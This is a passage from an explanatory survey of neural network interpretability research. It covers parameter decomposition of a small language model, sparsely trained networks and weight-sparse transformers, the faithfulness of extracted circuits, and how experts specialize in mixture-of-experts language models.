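Transcoders replace only MLP blocks, whereas parameter decomposition also divides the attention matrices. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to determine where to attend. Most query and key subcomponents in the second layer had substantial weights in several of its six heads.

One pair of query and key subcomponents makes the model attend to the previous few tokens. The query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. Both are strongest in a head that most researchers would call the "previous-token head", but they also have weights in other heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect.

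The same query subcomponent also works with a different key, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text, at different distances in different heads. A more selective query responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matters mainly when "it", "there" or "here" appears earlier in the text, because its matching keys respond to those words. This mechanism is crude, since it sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

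A behavior can therefore use several heads, and those heads can also take part in other behaviors. If the same is true in larger models, it would help explain why circuits made of whole heads are rarely specific to one task.

### From parts to a prediction

To study a particular behavior, the researchers take one prediction and look for the subcomponents it depends on. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 59%. They first searched for a small set of subcomponents that could produce this prediction on their own, and found six. Some pass the information that "princess" is female on to the next position, and the others respond to the verb "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. With only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 90%.

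The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but they are not a complete explanation because they do not hold back the parts of the model that favor other words. When the researchers put back the most harmful combination of the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. A search that accounted for such combinations kept 150 subcomponents, and even with this set the probability was only 44% in the worst case. Circuits from earlier studies may look simple because most researchers did not test them against harmful combinations.

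The same kind of search for "The prince lost" kept 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 in the princess example, 95 reappeared at the same positions, including those that respond to "lost". Part of the explanation of one sentence can therefore be reused for the next. But the graphs show only how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given input, not what function connects them. The researchers acknowledge that these explanations are incomplete.

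Individual subcomponents can also be hard to describe. A language model wrote a label of about eight words for each of the 10,000 most active ones, and the labels sometimes missed important details. One subcomponent in the princess example responds to female names, but also to some scientific text.

### Editing one subcomponent by hand

The researchers also tested whether they understood a subcomponent well enough to change what it does. They chose one in the third layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to ordinary colons. A subcomponent reads in one direction and writes in another, so they kept the reading direction and replaced the writing direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

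The researchers compared this edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples caused fewer side effects than the manual edit in the surrounding text, but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, it did better than the edit in both places. Manual editing may still be useful when examples are scarce or when people need to know exactly what has changed. The researchers say they picked a favorable case, because the model had several subcomponents used almost only for emoticons.

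### Grouping subcomponents into larger components

A mechanism may need several rank-one parts or extend over several layers. In the toy networks, researchers could see which subcomponents belonged together. For the language model, they used a clustering method that looks for the shortest description of which parts the model needs on each input. Its cost is

sum over all groups of *s* × (log₂ *k* + α × *n*)

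Here *s* is the number of times the model needs the group, *k* is the number of groups, and *n* is the number of subcomponents in the group. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify one of the *k* groups. The setting α determines how many bits it takes to describe the group's contents.

Suppose there are about 1,024 groups, so identifying one takes 10 bits, and the model needs two subcomponents 100 times each. Kept separate, they take 200 × (10 + α) bits, or 2,000 + 200α. If the model always needs them together, merging them reduces this to 100 × (10 + 2α), or 1,000 + 200α. If it never needs them together, merging increases it to 200 × (10 + 2α), or 2,000 + 400α. With α set to 5, merging saves bits when the model needs both together in more than 50 of the 100 cases where it needs each one.

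The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, usually a pair whose merger gives one of the lowest values of the objective. The researchers use the groups from the point where further merging stops lowering the objective. One resulting component combines a subcomponent from the second layer with two from the third, all of which respond to opening angle brackets.

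These groups differ from a task's sub-network because they are calculated without task labels. A component contains parts that the model needs at the same time. It may serve many tasks, as the parts that respond to "lost" do, and a task such as choosing a pronoun uses many components. To remove a task, an engineer would still have to find out which of its components other tasks need.

The clustering is the least developed part of the method. It only detects subcomponents that the model needs at the same position in the text, so it can't reliably join a query subcomponent to a key subcomponent that acts on an earlier word. The researchers did not tune α carefully. They rarely used the groups because single subcomponents were usually clear enough to interpret.

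### Cost and sensitivity to settings

The network that predicts the importances takes a lot of compute. In the toy experiments, it was a tiny network for each subcomponent, but for the language model, it was an eight-layer transformer. The transformer's published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as in the model it helps to explain. It is also a black box, although researchers can check its predictions by removing parts of the explained model and observing the output.

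The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as more or less ready for larger models, but the largest model tested is small by current standards. A model with 16 billion parameters is about 240 times as large. The researchers suggest that decomposing a model only for a chosen subset of text might require less compute.

Each new version has been less sensitive to its settings, but they still need tuning. Stochastic decomposition no longer needed *k*, but its results for toy networks with several layers still depended on the random starting values. One input activated many subcomponents it should not have needed if the penalty on importance was too low, and the 50 subcomponents leading out of the neurons split into about 100 if it was too high. The later paper traced much of this splitting to a technical flaw that allowed negative multipliers, and corrected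 the flaw. Even so, applying the adversarial method to a new model usually requires extensive tuning of the importance penalty and two learning rates.

This matters more for language models than for toy networks. Researchers can adjust the settings on a toy network until they get the mechanisms they expect, but they don't know what to expect in a language model, so they have to rely on indirect measures such as the output error and the number of components in use.

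### Whether a network has one true set of mechanisms

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network's weights are a sum of parts that can work separately. Braun and colleagues qualify this with "if such mechanisms exist", and the 2026 paper also treats their existence in larger networks as a philosophical assumption. Training will still return a set of components if the assumption is wrong, just as a circuit search can return one of several possible circuits.

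Because of superposition, the components need not correspond to features. The introduction represented red, green and blue as three evenly spaced arrows in two dimensions. If a layer passes both dimensions on unchanged, we might want one component per color, each reading and writing along its own arrow. But these three components add up to 1.5 times the original matrix. Shrinking them to two thirds of their size corrects the sum, but then the red component alone passes on only two thirds of a pure red. No size meets both requirements, so the method should treat the layer as one component that handles every color, as it did with the extra matrix in the pentagon network. This is sensible, because the layer does the same thing to all three colors, but it means that the layer's components don't provide a list of the colors the network represents.

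Interactions inside neurons are a more serious difficulty. If a neuron computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) and both inputs are 1, its output is 1. Removing the connection from either input lowers the output to 0, so the result cannot be divided between the two connections. The method can count both as important, but if most neurons combine many inputs in this way, it will find few parts to remove. On average, 205 of the small language model's 9,972 parts are needed, which suggests that most of its neurons do not work this way, although the higher loss and the worst-case failures show that the other parts still have some effect.

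It is also unclear how little the parts judged unimportant should affect the output. In the example with 1,000 small effects, removing a certain combination of parts harms the output even though no single part matters much. If the output had to withstand every such removal, the method would have to label nearly all the parts important. The researchers therefore consider complete resistance to harmful removals too strict, but they have no principled way to choose a lower standard. They suggest requiring enough resistance for the removals and edits that people plan to make.

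The answer also depends on how one measures simplicity, and the researchers know of no general measure. Rank and frequency of use serve as substitutes, and other substitutes might divide the same weights differently. The researchers propose that future versions order the parts by their effect on each output. A user could then choose between a short description that leaves out small effects and a longer one that reproduces the model more accurately.

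## Training networks that divide into task-specific parts

The methods described so far divide a network after it has been trained, and it is often unclear whether the division was already there or the method imposed it. Researchers can also train a network to be easier to divide. They have tried limiting the connections between its parts, keeping most of its weights at zero, and building it from separate expert sub-networks with a gate that chooses among them.

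### How few links it takes

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman built a network from two halves. Each half has 100 neurons that all connect to one another, and each receives its own picture of a handwritten digit. The network must output one of the two digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. The only information that needs to pass between the halves is whether their digits are odd or even, so each half could specialize in recognizing its own digit.

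The researchers varied the number of links in each direction from one to all 10,000 and measured specialization in three ways. They retrained a small output layer to see how well each half could name each digit. They trained masks for each digit and counted how many of the remaining weights lay in each half. They also checked how similar a half's activity stayed when one digit stayed the same and the other changed. For each measure, they calculated

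specialization = (score on own digit − score on other digit) / (sum of both scores)

If a half identifies its own digit correctly 90% of the time and the other digit 30% of the time, its specialization is (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.5.

On the retraining and similarity measures, specialization began to rise only when the network had fewer than 1% of the possible links. On the mask measure, it rose substantially when the network had fewer than about 11%. With about 18% of the links, a wiring diagram would still show two distinct halves, but they could have little or no specialization. This may help explain why Hod and colleagues found that clusters of strongly connected neurons were not specialized for particular image classes.

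Making the links between the halves very sparse separates the two jobs, but it doesn't show how either half does its job, because each is still a recurrent network with 10,000 internal connections. The experiment also used only 200 neurons and a task that needs almost no communication between the halves.

### A penalty on every connection

Béna and Goodman decided in advance where the two parts would be. Shi and colleagues let training determine this and added a penalty proportional to the average size of the weights. Shrinking a weight from 0.1 to zero lowers this penalty by 0.1, but would lower a penalty on squared weights by only 0.01. Shi and colleagues' penalty therefore pushes weights that contribute little all the way to zero, while a penalty on squared weights mostly shrinks large ones.

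Their main networks had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and learned five rules at once, calculating *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*) from two seven-bit numbers, *a* and *b*. The researchers trained 30 networks for each setting. Each rule's sub-network consisted of the weights that affected that rule's output most, up to a quarter of each weight matrix.

A stronger penalty made these sub-networks much smaller, while each one's accuracy on its own rule stayed close to the full network's. It also made the later layers more specialized. On a score that is higher when a weight matters mainly to one rule, the median for the deepest hidden-layer weights rose from 0.28 without a penalty to 0.88 with a fairly strong one. Penalizing squared weights instead produced sub-networks that were larger, less accurate and less specialized.

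The separation was far from complete. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues gave one rule five times the usual weight during training. When that rule was *ab* or *a*(*a* + *b*), each sub-network's accuracy, relative to the full network's, was about 16 to 19 percentage points higher on its own rule than on the other four. When the rule was *a*² or *b*², the difference was much smaller. Guessing would get roughly half the bits right, which limits how large the difference can be, but many weights were clearly still used for several rules.

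The sub-networks could also work in new combinations. Shi and colleagues fed the result of the addition sub-network into the multiplication sub-network to calculate *a*(*a* + *b*). They also calculated *a*² and *ab* separately and then added them. With strong penalties, both arrangements were at least as accurate as the full network, without any retraining. However, the researchers did the routing themselves, converting each result into a valid input and sending it to the next sub-network. Csordás and colleagues had suggested that ordinary networks fail to learn routing, and this experiment doesn't show that a penalty helps them learn it. Recombination also worked without a penalty, although the sub-networks were larger.

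The researchers chose the rules, so they know what each sub-network calculates, but the tests don't show how it does the calculation. They repeated the main result with logic rules, digit images and a tiny transformer. The networks in these experiments were all far smaller than the language models in use.

### Recovering the steps of a task by pruning

Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, wanted to find a task's steps without specifying them first. They began with logic functions whose structure they knew. In one, two outputs depend only on the first two of four inputs, and the other two depend only on the last two. An ordinary network can learn this function perfectly without showing this division. They measured the strength of every path from an input to an output by multiplying the weights along it. In networks with two or three hidden layers, paths between unrelated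 inputs and outputs were not reliably weaker than the paths the function needs.

Their method removes units and then connections:

1. Train the network, remove the hidden units that affect the error least, and train again. Repeat this until accuracy falls.
2. Return to the last network that was as accurate as the original and continue in smaller steps, until no more units can go.
3. Do the same with connections, starting with the smallest weights.
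4. Group units in the same layer that feed the same later units, and join groups in different layers that have strong connections.

The order of removing units and connections matters when several later steps reuse a result that depends on many inputs. Removing connections first usually failed to isolate the units for such a result. Patil and colleagues suspect that this removes a few connections from every unit, so no unit keeps enough. Removing whole units first forces the network to share the remaining units.

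The method recovered the known hierarchy for many logic functions and for two tasks with handwritten digits. For a small logic function, the result resembles a wiring diagram that a person could check step by step. But the many rounds of removal and retraining change the network, so the final version may divide the task in a way that the original did not. The method also needs repeated training, and Patil and colleagues did not apply it to language models.

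### Language models with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and usually fell to its final level over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places, which should reduce superposition.

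They then tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to keep as few individual neurons and channels as possible while meeting a set standard of performance, and held the removed ones at their average activations. The neurons and channels that remained formed the circuit for that task. On average, the circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged performance on its task.

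A person can follow the whole calculation in the quotation-mark circuit, which has only 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

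A second circuit determines whether a list is inside another list, and so whether to close it with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over the preceding text, and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realized that this method should fail on long lists. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the circuit describes something the model does.

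These examples are favorable because the researchers chose tasks that looked simple. They explained three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and were less successful with the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

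### The cost of sparse weights

For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run.

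Some of this inefficiency is due to training methods that researchers could improve, and some is due to the hardware. AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up the blocks. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks and about 60 trillion on its other processing units. Gao and colleagues conclude that models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also had not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed both problems.

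Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with about 416 million parameters and set up to 90% of the weights to zero. A model with 75% of its weights at zero has roughly 100 million nonzero weights, but these models only had to predict steps in simple logic proofs. Some proofs required one rule and others combined several. In a sparse model, the circuit for combined proofs included parts that were missing from the circuits for single rules. Removing these parts lowered accuracy on combined proofs but had little effect on single-rule proofs, so the model had some parts specifically for combining rules.

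Instead of training large sparse models, researchers could study small ones and look for the same circuits in large dense models. The bracket mistake gives this plan some support, but Sheng and Fu found that whether circuits match can depend on how they are compared. The dense and sparse models had low overlap when the researchers compared groups of connections. Overlap was much higher when they compared attention heads, but this result did not hold once they chose at random between heads with equal scores. Separately trained models can also do the same thing in different places, so low overlap doesn't prove that their mechanisms differ.

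Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with "bridges", small maps that translate activations between a sparse model and an existing dense one. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then used a bridge to carry the change over to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and the dense model had only four layers.

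### Small circuits that mislead

A sparse model's circuit can be easy to understand and still be wrong. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, as expected, but the mask search could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. In a nonsense task, the right next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A circuit with about 30 nodes got over 95% of these right, while the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

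In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could then succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second method. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that relied on it.

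Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training. The searches set removed activations to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. Drori thinks using averages might have produced more faithful circuits. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition recommended testing circuits against the most harmful combinations of removals, as the newest version of that method does.

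### Interpreting single weights and neurons

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing these places, such as "after a verb of speaking". The researchers tested each rule on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage caused by removing it everywhere, and restoring it only in the other places could undo at most 25%. A rule also failed if it applied to more than half of the text.

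| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a short description that worked. Sparse training makes a model more decomposable, but most of its nonzero weights still have no such description. These descriptions also specify only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

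A related approach limits how many neurons are active instead of how many weights are nonzero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block be active at a time. A language model described what activates a neuron, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would activate on new text. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

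For 14 of 15 further examples, the researchers found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept the probability of the right next word at 95% or more of its original value. Each circuit covers only one prompt, and the test sets all other neurons to zero, as Drori's did, so the single-neuron results are stronger evidence than the small-circuit results. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires MLP blocks only about 2.3 times as wide to predict text equally well. If this held for larger models, the approach might scale better than sparse weights, but they tested only this kind of small model.

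### Experts and a gate

A mixture of experts consists of several smaller networks, called experts, and a gate (or router) that decides which of them to use for each input. In a language model, the experts usually replace the MLP block in a layer, and the gate chooses a few for each token. The layer's output is

sum over the chosen experts of (gate's weight for the expert × expert's output)

Many large language models use this design because it saves compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, processes each token with about 6% of the experts in a layer. Since each expert is a separate network, the model already seems to be divided into parts.

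Training rewards only the accuracy of the experts' combined answer. Two experts could divide handwritten digits into odd and even or into thick and thin, or they could share every digit, and the error would be the same if the combined answers were equally good. Chance also affects how the experts divide the work. An expert learns mainly from the examples the gate sends it, so one that does slightly better early on may receive more examples and improve further.

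*Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks* (Krishnamurthy and Watkins, 2021) examined how such gates divide tasks. On a simple problem with six groups of points, two experts divided the groups neatly. On handwritten digits, the gate used only three of five experts and sent most images to one of them. It also divided the 7s and the 9s between two experts. In a mix of digits and clothing pictures, one expert handled both sandals and the digit 4.

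They then tested whether a clearer division would have been less accurate. They trained each of five experts on two digits, trained a gate to choose among them and used this gate to train five new experts. The resulting network kept the clear division, and it learned faster and made fewer errors than one trained with the gate that had divided the digits poorly. Ordinary joint training had therefore failed to produce a division that was clearer and more accurate. However, the researchers could create this division only because they already knew the ten classes, and nobody has a comparable list for everything a language model does.

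### What experts in language models do

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared experts with the MLP blocks of dense language models. For 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of code, they tested how well one neuron or a small group could detect the concept. Single neurons did better in experts than in dense models, especially when the gate chose a smaller share of the experts. The comparison may favor experts because the researchers used the best expert in the best layer for each concept, and a model with many experts offers many candidates. They also tested that expert only on tokens the gate had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted.

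Herbst and colleagues also had a language model label hundreds of experts and checked the labels on new text. They conclude that experts specialize in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a system for typesetting documents), rather than whole subjects such as biology. The labels make it easier to understand what an expert does, but not how it does it, because each expert is still a network with many neurons.

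Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts of six models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used text from five domains: chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each domain, they scored every neuron by

√(sum over tokens of (gate's weight × activation)²) × size of the neuron's output weights

and kept the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for different domains and about 6% by chance. Format mattered too. Multiple-choice questions and free-form text in the same domain shared only about 35% of their top neurons, averaged over several cutoffs.

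Zhou and colleagues found that neurons important to only one domain were concentrated in a minority of experts. For each domain, 13% to 23% of the experts, depending on the model, held unusually many of these neurons, and together they held 66% to 83% of them. The gate also used these experts more for their own domain than for others. But the same experts contained neurons important to other domains, so removing an expert to disable one subject would probably damage others.

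This fits the narrow operations that Herbst and colleagues describe, because an expert that closes brackets could be useful in both mathematics and code. In models of practical size, experts are therefore separate networks with recognizable preferences, but they aren't divided by subject. A description of an expert may also go out of date during training. Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking of neurons kept changing during the main phase of training, even when the ranking of whole experts looked stable. The neuron ranking hardly changed in the later phase, when developers refine a model's behavior, so descriptions written after the main phase are more likely to last.
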